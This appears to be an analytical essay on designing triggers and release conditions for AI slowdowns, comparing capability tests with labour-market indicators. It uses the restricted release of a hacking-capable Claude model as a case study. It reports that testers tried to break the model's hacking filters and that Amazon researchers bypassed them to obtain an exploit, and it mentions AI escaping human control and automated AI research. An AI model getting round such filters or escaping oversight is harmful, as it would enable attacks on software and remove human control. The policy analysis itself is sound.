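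The organisers also say that Anthropic lobbied to weaken AI safety bills (Constantin, 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*). One example may be California's SB 1047, which Anthropic opposed in 2024 before endorsing the far weaker SB 53 (Lansing, 2026, *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*). But after legislators amended SB 1047, Anthropic told California's governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though the governor still vetoed it.

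Amodei's defence is that a careful company at the frontier can start a "race to the top". If engineers choose Anthropic because of some safety practice, its rivals adopt the practice to compete for staff. He adds that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that he said at the stock market launch that "an obsession with safety" had been part of the company from the start. Mowshowitz replies that this competition also draws rivals into racing towards superintelligence, and that even the best current safety practices are badly inadequate.

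The statement doesn't say who should decide instead, and its signatories would struggle to agree. They include Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Critics of Amodei's plan are also divided. Sacks thinks it would burden start-ups, while the safety experts in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) warn that it would still allow dangerous progress.

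Noah (2026) argues in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI* that the government should regulate AI but should not leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. That seems right even if both companies are sincere, because outsiders can't verify an executive's sincerity and a rule has to work after the executive has left.

### People who never chose the change

A clerk who loses a job to AI never agreed to the change and probably had no chance to vote on it. A capability trigger gives the clerk no say, because it responds only to what a model can do. An absorption indicator measures effects on people, such as a fall in employment, which the public can understand without a security clearance. Fauchet, an engineering professor, argues in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises* (2026) that for most families the most pressing danger from AI is to their jobs.

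But a rule that protects one group can hurt people who don't show up in employment figures. Suppose a limit on legal AI saves the jobs of 20,000 paralegals but makes 5 million people each pay $200 a year more for legal help. That is $1 billion a year, or $50,000 for each job. Some clients will also go without a lawyer. The paralegals know exactly what they stand to lose and will organise, while hardly any of the clients will notice the extra cost.

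Workers can capture regulators, just as companies can. In North Carolina, practising dentists held most of the seats on the state board that regulated dentistry. When beauty salons began whitening teeth for less than dentists charged, the board ordered them to stop, mostly in response to complaints from dentists worried about prices. In 2015 the US Supreme Court ruled that the board was not immune from competition law. A panel of accountants that decided how fast AI could take over accounting would be similarly tempted to protect its members' income.

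A power to slow AI because of its social effects is also hard to limit. Almost any useful technology puts somebody out of work, so a government could nearly always find a reason to act. It might restrict AI at a newspaper that criticises the government but not in a donor's warehouses. Governments often stretch emergency powers. In 2025, for example, President Trump used a 1977 law about unusual foreign threats to impose tariffs on goods from nearly every country.

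This objection is weaker when the slowdown applies to adoption. Governments already regulate how firms dismiss people, and since 1989 US law has required most employers with at least 100 workers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff. Extending that to six months when AI replaces the workers would be a modest step. Forbidding a company to train a model because clerks might lose their jobs would go much further, since it would also prevent every other use of the model.

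### Using harm to win consent

An absorption trigger lets people object once harm reaches an agreed level. Some philosophers would go further and use harm to create the political will for a ban. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne suggested allowing AI accidents to happen and treating them as warnings. In *Automation and Its Discontents*, an article in the journal Philosophy of AI, Sterri and Skjelbred reply that a useful accident may never come, because companies would call a small one a fixable fault and a very large one might come too late. They propose using unrest over lost jobs instead.

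Their argument starts with AI replacing many workers at once. Some don't retrain, because they expect AI to take the next job too. Their anger spreads through trade unions, and perhaps to owners of small businesses, until governments agree on an enforceable international ban on frontier research. The workers want to protect their jobs, but the ban also makes everyone safer from extremely powerful AI.

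The plan depends on speed, because if jobs disappear gradually, new ones appear, governments make small concessions, and people blame themselves for failing to learn new skills. Sterri and Skjelbred write that workers "need to feel the pain to rise to the occasion". They therefore suggest that AI safety advocates might have to support faster automation for a time and oppose measures that soften its effects, including labour protections and a universal basic income.

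They admit that this is ethically dubious and could go badly wrong. Mass unemployment might bring an authoritarian government to power, raise tensions between countries or leave more skilled people willing to commit atrocities. In its defence, they argue that society normally allows firms to replace workers with machines, as long as workers get proper notice, because automation benefits nearly everyone in the long run. They consider this much better than allowing accidents, which they see as closer to terrorism.

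That defence doesn't fit the plan, because the long-run benefits of automation can justify the harm to workers only if those benefits arrive, and a ban would stop AI before many of them did. Opposing aid is also worse than allowing firms to automate, because it deliberately leaves people without help so that they will be angry enough to help the plan succeed.

The plan may also require secrecy. Sterri and Skjelbred expect that some advocates would speed up automation while others organised the people it hurt, and they leave open whether this could work without the public finding out. A majority won this way would not have given informed consent, because people would be supporting a ban without knowing that some of its sponsors had wanted them to lose their jobs.

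Workers' anger over job losses might not bring about an end to AI research. In the United States, the clearest change so far is a gap in young people's employment that has widened over more than three years, and Sterri and Skjelbred think such gradual displacement prevents a movement from forming. Angry workers might also demand limits on AI in the workplace instead of an end to research. Sterri and Skjelbred warn that a ban on deployment alone would be dangerous, because research would continue and much stronger models would arrive all at once when the ban failed.

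They also consider the objection that AI could become dangerous before it has replaced enough workers. They answer that investors need to see profitable products along the way, so automation should come first. This answer is less reassuring now that companies use their strongest models internally. VandeHei and Allen report that in late November, many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believed their most powerful internal models could no longer be released safely.

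Campaigners may reasonably use harm to argue for a slowdown if they did not cause or prolong it. Many safety laws followed disasters, and the people who argued for those laws had usually tried to prevent the disaster or help its victims. A legislature can seek consent before the harm occurs, without secrecy, by publishing the trigger in advance and providing aid for people who lose their jobs.

### Whose unemployment counts?

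A slowdown of AI development in the United States would affect people everywhere, because many leading developers are American. Many democratic theorists think everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. Robert Goodin, a political philosopher, argued in 2007 that this principle, taken seriously, would give nearly everyone a vote on nearly everything. No such electorate exists, so governments would have to agree on whose figures to use.

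Differences in employment figures make it difficult for countries to share a trigger. In 2025 unemployment was above 30 per cent in South Africa and below 3 per cent in Japan, so a trigger of 10 per cent would have been met all year in South Africa and never in Japan. The trigger could use the change in unemployment instead of its level, but governments would still have to combine the figures. If unemployment rose by 4 points in a country with 170 million workers and stayed the same in one with 600 million, the combined rate would rise by only 0.9 points, and a two-point trigger would not be met even though the first country was in crisis. Letting any one country set off the trigger would avoid this, but each country added would make a false alarm more likely.

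Public opinion on AI differs widely between countries. Stanford's AI Index for 2025 reported that 83 per cent of people surveyed in China saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products, compared with 39 per cent in the United States. A trigger based on public concern could therefore slow AI in one country but not in its main rival.

Poorer countries might lose most from a halt to AI development. In a rural clinic with no radiologist, a nurse might use AI to look for tuberculosis in chest X-rays. If American job losses halted the training of new models, the nurse would wait longer for a better one and would have no vote on the decision. A limit on how fast American firms replace clerks with AI would not affect the clinic. A country that is losing jobs to AI therefore has a much better claim to slow adoption at home than to slow development for everyone.

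A shared technical limit avoids some of these disputes. An engineered virus or an AI that has escaped human control can cross any border, so every government has a reason to prevent both. A test can also give the same result in China and the United States, and governments do not have to agree on how much unemployment is tolerable. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has endorsed a call by Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact based on the principle that humans must always control AI. Turning that principle into a limit will be harder. Fauchet thinks anything less than a global agreement will fail, but asks who would monitor one and expects any standard to need revision within a year or two.

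Nuclear testing shows both the appeal of a numerical limit and the difficulty of verifying it. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to conduct underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons. The limit was a single number that applied to both sides, but each had to estimate the size of the other's explosions from the tremors, and they disagreed about how to do so. The treaty did not enter into force until 1990, after they had negotiated stronger inspections. A limit on AI capabilities could be even harder to verify, because a new capability produces no tremor for other countries to measure.

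A technical limit isn't automatically fair either. If the United States and China set it between themselves, the rest of the world has to live with their view of acceptable risk. Other countries could at least have seats on the body that reviews the limit, and some of the testers could come from countries with no leading AI company.

### Automatic rules, votes and appeals

A trigger can start a slowdown automatically, or it can require a legislature to vote on one. Automatic rules are faster and leave less time for lobbying once billions of dollars depend on the result. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, has compared political institutions dealing with AI to Treebeard, the slow-speaking tree in The Lord of the Rings. But a vote lets legislators take account of things the rule's drafters missed, such as a rise in unemployment that has nothing to do with AI.

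Even an automatic rule binds a legislature only until the legislature votes to change it. In 2011 Congress passed a law that would cut spending automatically if the two parties failed to agree on a plan to reduce the deficit. They failed, the cuts began in March 2013, and by the end of that year Congress had voted to make them smaller for the next two years.

The procedure for closing American military bases is fast but still lets Congress vote. Every member of Congress has a reason to save the base at home, so from 1990 an independent commission drew up a single list of closures. If the president approved the list, the closures went ahead unless Congress rejected all of it within 45 days, which it never did. A capability trigger could work the same way. The slowdown would start when independent testers reported that a model had crossed the threshold, and Congress could cancel it only by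 a public vote.

That would suit employment data less well, because the harm builds up more slowly and a fall in hiring may have several causes. An absorption indicator could instead trigger a public hearing and a vote within 60 days. Legislators would then have to defend any failure to act, and they could hear from patients and consumers as well as the workers counted in the data.

An expiry date matters most when a legislature is too divided to pass anything, because the slowdown then ends unless legislators agree to renew it, rather than continuing until they agree to repeal it. For a limit on adoption, a short expiry date is a good safeguard against protecting an industry indefinitely. It is riskier for a limit on a dangerous model, which will be just as dangerous when the limit lapses. The law could instead restrict such a model until it passes its tests, and require the regulator to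 publish its reasons every 90 days for keeping the restriction.

Companies also need a way to appeal, because testers make mistakes. A restriction on a dangerous model should stay in force during the appeal, since a developer could never take back weights it released in the meantime. To keep this fair, the law could require a decision within 30 days. An employer appealing against a limit on layoffs could continue them during the appeal only if it agreed to compensate the workers if it lost.

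Some of the evidence in an appeal about weapons will have to stay secret. British courts handle a similar problem in national security cases by appointing special advocates, security-cleared lawyers who can challenge evidence on behalf of someone not allowed to see it. An AI tribunal could give the developer's opponents the same help. Unions, patients' groups and other members of the public should be able to appeal too, including when a regulator decides that no trigger has been met. If only companies can appeal, regulators will learn that they get taken to court only when they slow AI.

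## Can one scheme combine both kinds of trigger?

One scheme can use both kinds of trigger if each danger has its own trigger and its own slowdown. Basing a single decision on both triggers works badly, because a weapons test and an employment survey measure different things.

A hybrid scheme, which uses both kinds of trigger, could take five main forms. A slowdown could start when either trigger fires, or only when both do. A regulator could combine measures of capability and readiness in a weighted index and act on the total. A dangerous capability could start a slowdown that lasts until society is ready. Or each trigger could start a different response, such as holding back a model that has a dangerous capability and limiting layoffs when society can't absorb the change.

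### Either trigger, or both

Suppose a capability trigger gives a false alarm in 10 per cent of cases where no slowdown is needed and misses 30 per cent of cases where one is. For an absorption trigger, the figures are 20 and 40 per cent. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so a mistake by one doesn't change the chance of a mistake by the other.

If either trigger is enough, the scheme misses a danger only when both triggers miss it, which happens for 12 per cent of dangers (0.3 × 0.4). It gives a false alarm in 28 per cent of cases where there is no danger (1 − 0.9 × 0.8), because one trigger firing by mistake is enough. If both triggers have to fire, false alarms fall to 2 per cent (0.1 × 0.2), but the scheme misses 58 per cent of dangers (1 − 0.7 × 0.6).

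Compared with the capability trigger alone, the "either" rule detects 18 more of every 100 dangerous cases but gives 18 more false alarms in every 100 harmless ones. If dangerous and harmless cases are equally common, this trade is worthwhile only when a miss does more harm than a false alarm. The "both" rule gives eight fewer false alarms than the capability trigger but misses 28 more dangers, so on the same assumption it is worthwhile only when a false alarm is at least three and a half times as bad as a miss. Someone worried about an engineered pandemic would consider a miss worse than a false alarm and so would choose "either".

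It is optimistic to assume that the two triggers' errors are independent. If a company keeps its strongest model for its own research, outside testers may not see it and employers can't yet use it to replace workers, so both triggers could fail to fire for the same reason. If the absorption trigger missed every danger that the capability trigger missed, the "either" rule would miss 30 per cent of dangers, the same as the capability trigger alone.

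A bigger problem is that these sums hold only if both triggers are meant to detect the same danger. Suppose the capability trigger tracks weapons and the absorption trigger tracks job loss, and a model that could help make a virus arrives while employment is healthy. The absorption trigger has nothing to detect, so it fires only by mistake, 20 per cent of the time. The table shows how often each rule would start a slowdown in this case.

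| What is happening | "Either" starts a slowdown | "Both" starts a slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Neither danger | 28% | 2% |
| Weapons danger only | 76% | 14% |
| Job loss only | 64% | 6% |
| Both dangers | 88% | 42% |

Under the "both" rule, the government would ignore 86 per cent of weapons dangers until jobs also began to disappear. The "either" rule does better, but it misses 24 per cent of weapons dangers instead of 12. Its detection rate is 6 percentage points higher than the capability trigger's only because false alarms in the employment data sometimes happen to coincide with a weapons danger.

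A scheme that slows AI when either trigger is met uses one response for two different problems. If that response is a halt in training, a fall in hiring would stop work on new models but would not help a clerk whose employer is installing an existing one. If it is a limit on adoption, evidence that a model can help make weapons would stop an insurer from automating its claims but leave attackers with access to the model. Ending the slowdown is also awkward, because a developer could fix the weapons problem in a month and then have to wait two years for the labour market to recover.

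Requiring both triggers before a slowdown makes more sense when the harm depends on both a capable model and an unready society. A model that is good at hacking does little damage if hospitals and power companies patch their software within days. But under this rule, if either trigger wrongly fails to fire, a needed slowdown won't happen. It would be safer to set the capability threshold according to society's readiness. A regulator could tolerate a stronger hacking model when the median organisation takes ten days to patch a flaw than when it takes 43.

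Combining indicators works best when they all measure one danger. felipecalerof suggests combining them to detect a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI software at an accelerating rate. No single trigger seems good enough, so a government could track how much more productive AI makes researchers, how much of a company's computing power goes to AI that works on the company's own research, and how fast test scores are rising. A company could hide one of these more easily than all three.

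### Averaging the readings

A weighted index, which looks like a compromise between requiring either trigger and requiring both, can let good employment figures cancel out a dangerous capability. Suppose a regulator scores weapons capability and labour-market stress from 0 to 100, averages them, and starts a slowdown at 60. A new model scores 90 for weapons while labour-market stress is only 20. The average is 55, so no slowdown starts. If a recession then raises the stress score to 40, the average becomes 65 and the same model triggers a slowdown.

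Changing the weights doesn't solve this. For the combined score to reach 60 in the first case, the weapons score would need at least 57 per cent of the weight. Now suppose AI causes a jobs crisis, with labour-market stress at 90 and weapons capability at 30. The combined score would then reach 60 only if the weapons score had at most 50 per cent of the weight, so no choice of weights works in both cases. Lowering the threshold to 57 would make it possible, but two middling scores of 57 would then also start a slowdown. Multiplying the scores would be worse, because a labour-market score of zero would make the combined score zero, however high the weapons score was.

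The weights also hide a political decision about how many lost jobs are equivalent to a given risk of an epidemic. Legislators should make such decisions openly. Kaplan's measures avoid this problem because they cover only AI and its developers, but they could still offset one another if averaged.

### Starting with a capability and ending with readiness

A more promising scheme would start a slowdown when AI reaches a dangerous capability and end it when society is ready for that capability. The capability test can give early warning, and the readiness test fits the purpose of the slowdown, which is to give society time to prepare. The closest real example is Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people.

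Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. Willison (2026) explained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* that the company wanted to give the software industry time to prepare. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to large technology and security companies, such as Microsoft, Apple, Google and CrowdStrike, as well as the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software and promised up to $100 million in usage credits, according to Satellite Today's *Anthropic Launches Project Glasswing for Cybersecurity* (2026).

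On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members in over 15 countries, including organisations in power, water and healthcare. The company estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people.

Some defenders used the time well. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier Claude model. Progress was slower in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly. Companies fixing their own code had patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with a weaker, publicly available model.

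The open-source backlog kept growing. By 2 November, according to Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (2026), the company had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 projects, and maintainers had patched 629 of them, about 12 per cent. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports only 217 fixes. Only 15 of those had come since early September, while Claude models had found nearly 12,000 more possible flaws.

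The two figures differ because VulnCheck counted the flaws marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while the larger figure includes every fix that maintainers published, whether or not they had replied to Anthropic (Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*). Neither figure includes flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly fixed in their own products. The project's full benefit is therefore larger than either count, perhaps much larger, but outsiders can't measure it. The security expert Bruce Schneier had complained in June that Anthropic was withholding details and asking people to trust it (Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*).

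The restriction ended before most of this work was done. On 9 June, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Fable 5, a public model of the same class. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that the company's safeguards were now "robust enough for a general release". A week earlier, Anthropic had written that it had not yet built the safeguards it needed and that, as far as it knew, no other developer had either.

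The main safeguard was a set of filters that detected requests about hacking and passed them to a weaker model. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours trying to find a general way around the filters and failed, although Britain's AI Security Institute made some progress in a brief test. Anthropic also launched Mythos 5, the same model without the hacking filters, but only for Glasswing partners. The public therefore got most of the model's abilities while the most dangerous ones stayed restricted.

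So a capability triggered the restriction, but better safeguards, not society's readiness, ended it. Anthropic had said in April that a general release would depend on new safeguards. This condition was practical because the company could meet it through its own work, without waiting for thousands of volunteers. But it protects unpatched software only as long as the filters hold.

Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's filters and got it to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to write code exploiting a flaw. On 12 June, three days after the release, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

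In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that the order gave no details of the security concern and that public models could find the same flaws. It argued that applying this standard to every company would stop essentially all new releases. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government lifted the controls on 30 June, after the company trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases.

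Nobody had said in advance which finding would start such a ban or what would end it. Fortune (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the government's work with Anthropic as ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests, a far vaguer condition than blocking one technique. The ban also took Mythos 5 away from defenders for two weeks, until the government let some American organisations use it again on 26 June.

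### When readiness never arrives

Waiting for maintainers to patch every flaw Anthropic had reported might have delayed the model's public release for years. The number of patched flaws rose from 97 in late May to 629 in early November, or about 100 a month if the two counts are comparable. At that rate, patching the remaining 4,458 would take nearly four years, even if Anthropic reported no new ones. But in June the company expected many other developers to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. After that, withholding its own model would protect the public much less.

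This is deadlock, in which a slowdown can't end because its release condition is never met, even if everyone is working hard. Here, the tool that helps defenders also adds to their backlog, so a rule that required an empty backlog would penalise them for looking for flaws. A fixed list, such as the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported by 22 May, is better because maintainers can finish it. Money would help too, and in August Anthropic announced a $35 million fund for open-source security (Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026)).

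Some people may also prefer deadlock, since anyone who wants AI slowed has a reason to keep an institution unready. A definite list and an outside inspector make that harder, but a legislature can still refuse to fund the work.

felipecalerof gives several reasons why waiting during a deadlock is harmful. During a long slowdown, chips and algorithms keep improving, so more companies and countries can afford to break the limit and each has more to gain by doing so. This growing gap between what developers are allowed to build and what they could build is the overhang. If the limit ends suddenly, progress may briefly be faster than it would have been otherwise. A developer that spends a long time close to a dangerous capability also gives thieves longer to steal its models.

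The extra time may also become less useful. After a few years, defenders may have done all they can with existing models and need experience with slightly stronger ones. On the other hand, felipecalerof notes that a slowdown lasting several years would reduce demand for chips, which would slow hardware progress and the growth of the overhang.

One solution is a slowdown that eases on a set schedule unless someone decides otherwise. For example, a cap on computing power for AI research could rise by 5 per cent each quarter unless the regulator voted to hold it. If the regulator were deadlocked for two years, the cap would rise by 48 per cent, so development could continue without a sudden jump. felipecalerof would also let a company use more computing power if a regulator approved its safety case, a documented argument that it could manage faster progress. This would give the companies most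 eager to end the slowdown a reason to do the work a safety case requires.

Letting restrictions weaken by default is too risky for some dangers. If only one company has a model that could help kill millions of people, the restriction should continue until the model is safe, even if the regulator is deadlocked. But a restriction on one company can reasonably expire if rivals are about to publish equally dangerous models. The law can also allow more than one way for a restriction to end. For example, Anthropic could release Fable 5 without waiting for every flaw to be patched because filters reduced the danger instead.

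Access can also widen in stages. Glasswing grew from about 50 organisations to about 200, and in August Anthropic made Mythos 5 available through a security product. Each step required a smaller judgement about readiness than a full public release would have.

### A separate response for each danger

The remaining design gives each trigger its own response. This fits Sarma and colleagues' view that security measures should follow demonstrated capabilities, while labour policy can follow observed economic effects.

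They would judge a capability by whether it changes the existing risk, for instance by giving attackers an advantage over defenders or defeating current safeguards against biological weapons. This is a good way to bring society's readiness into a capability trigger, because the regulator considers only the defences relevant to that danger, not unrelated strengths such as high employment.

Sarma and colleagues also give two examples of concrete triggers. One is AI completing multi-week software projects without human help, and the other is AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. These would prompt governments to reconsider plans that assume slow progress, but not necessarily to slow AI. A scheme could place some triggers like these before the ones that start a slowdown, so that officials have a plan ready.

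The caps and taxes that felipecalerof proposes apply the same principle to the slowdown itself, because each is meant to act on the source of the harm. A general tax on AI use would do little about weapons, since that danger comes mainly from how capable a model is, not how many people use it. The tax is better suited to job loss, which depends more on use.

If each trigger starts its own response, it keeps its own error rates. In the invented example, there is still a 28 per cent chance of at least one false alarm when neither danger exists. Out of 100 such cases, only the labour-market response starts in 18, only the dangerous-capability response starts in eight, and both start in two. A false alarm about hiring might delay layoffs for a few months, but it wouldn't stop medical researchers from getting a new model.

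Separate responses can still interfere with each other. A tax on AI use would push some companies towards open-weight models, which nobody can monitor, so a policy meant to protect jobs could make hacking easier. A limit on replacing workers with AI could also slow a hospital that wants to automate its software patching, so the limit would need an exemption for security work.

The stronger objection is that some harms don't belong to just one kind of trigger. Very rapid automation could both destroy jobs and produce new weapons capabilities. If AI takes over AI research, a capability trigger may detect that, but the case for a slowdown depends partly on how fast society can adapt. Waiting for employment figures to confirm the damage would be a mistake, because AI might automate several more occupations in the meantime.

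This objection holds for automated research, but not for all rapid job loss. Genewein and colleagues note that AI could disrupt job markets even if frontier models stopped improving, because existing models keep getting cheaper to run. They estimate that the cost of a given task falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a task that needs $1 billion of computing today would cost about $250,000 in six years. Falling costs alone would not set off a capability trigger, so this kind of automation still calls for a response based on adoption.

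It is better to treat automated research as a separate danger, with its own indicators, and to respond to it by limiting research. Anthropic's June plan does part of this, because automated research is one of its four grounds for blocking a model. But job loss is not among those grounds, so the plan couldn't be used to slow research that threatened only people's livelihoods.

A hybrid scheme could give employment data a limited role. Suppose measures of AI progress have already triggered a limit on research, and hiring then collapses across many occupations. That would be evidence that society is struggling with the pace, and the regulator could tighten the limit. A healthy labour market shouldn't loosen it, because the risks of new weapons and of losing control of AI would remain. The law would also need to cap how far the regulator could tighten the limit, or concern about jobs could become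 a reason to stop almost any research.

### Conditions for a coherent hybrid

A coherent hybrid needs an answer for every cell in a table like this one, whose entries are only illustrations.

| Danger | What starts the slowdown | What slows | What ends it | If that never happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on software | A model can exploit flaws faster than hospitals and power companies patch them | Public release of the hacking ability | Filters withstand outside testing, or patching becomes fast enough | Access widens in steps as rivals' models catch up |
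| Job loss | Hiring falls in many exposed occupations, and a review finds that AI is a main cause | Replacement of workers in those occupations | Most displaced workers find jobs at similar pay | The limit expires unless legislators renew it |
| Runaway AI research | Several measures show that progress has doubled in speed | Computing power for AI research | Developers show that they can supervise faster progress | The cap rises slowly unless the regulator holds it |

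Everything in a row has to concern the same danger, and the slowdown has to act on the cause of that danger. Somebody must be able to meet the release condition. A regulator may tighten a response using evidence from another row if that evidence bears on the same danger, but a good reading in one row must never cancel an alarm in another.

The law also has to settle which response takes priority when two conflict. Priority should go to the response to the harm that is harder to undo. For example, if a tax meant to protect jobs is driving companies towards open-weight models with dangerous hacking abilities, the government should reduce the tax, because it can't recall the models but can pay displaced workers more to make up for the protection they lose.
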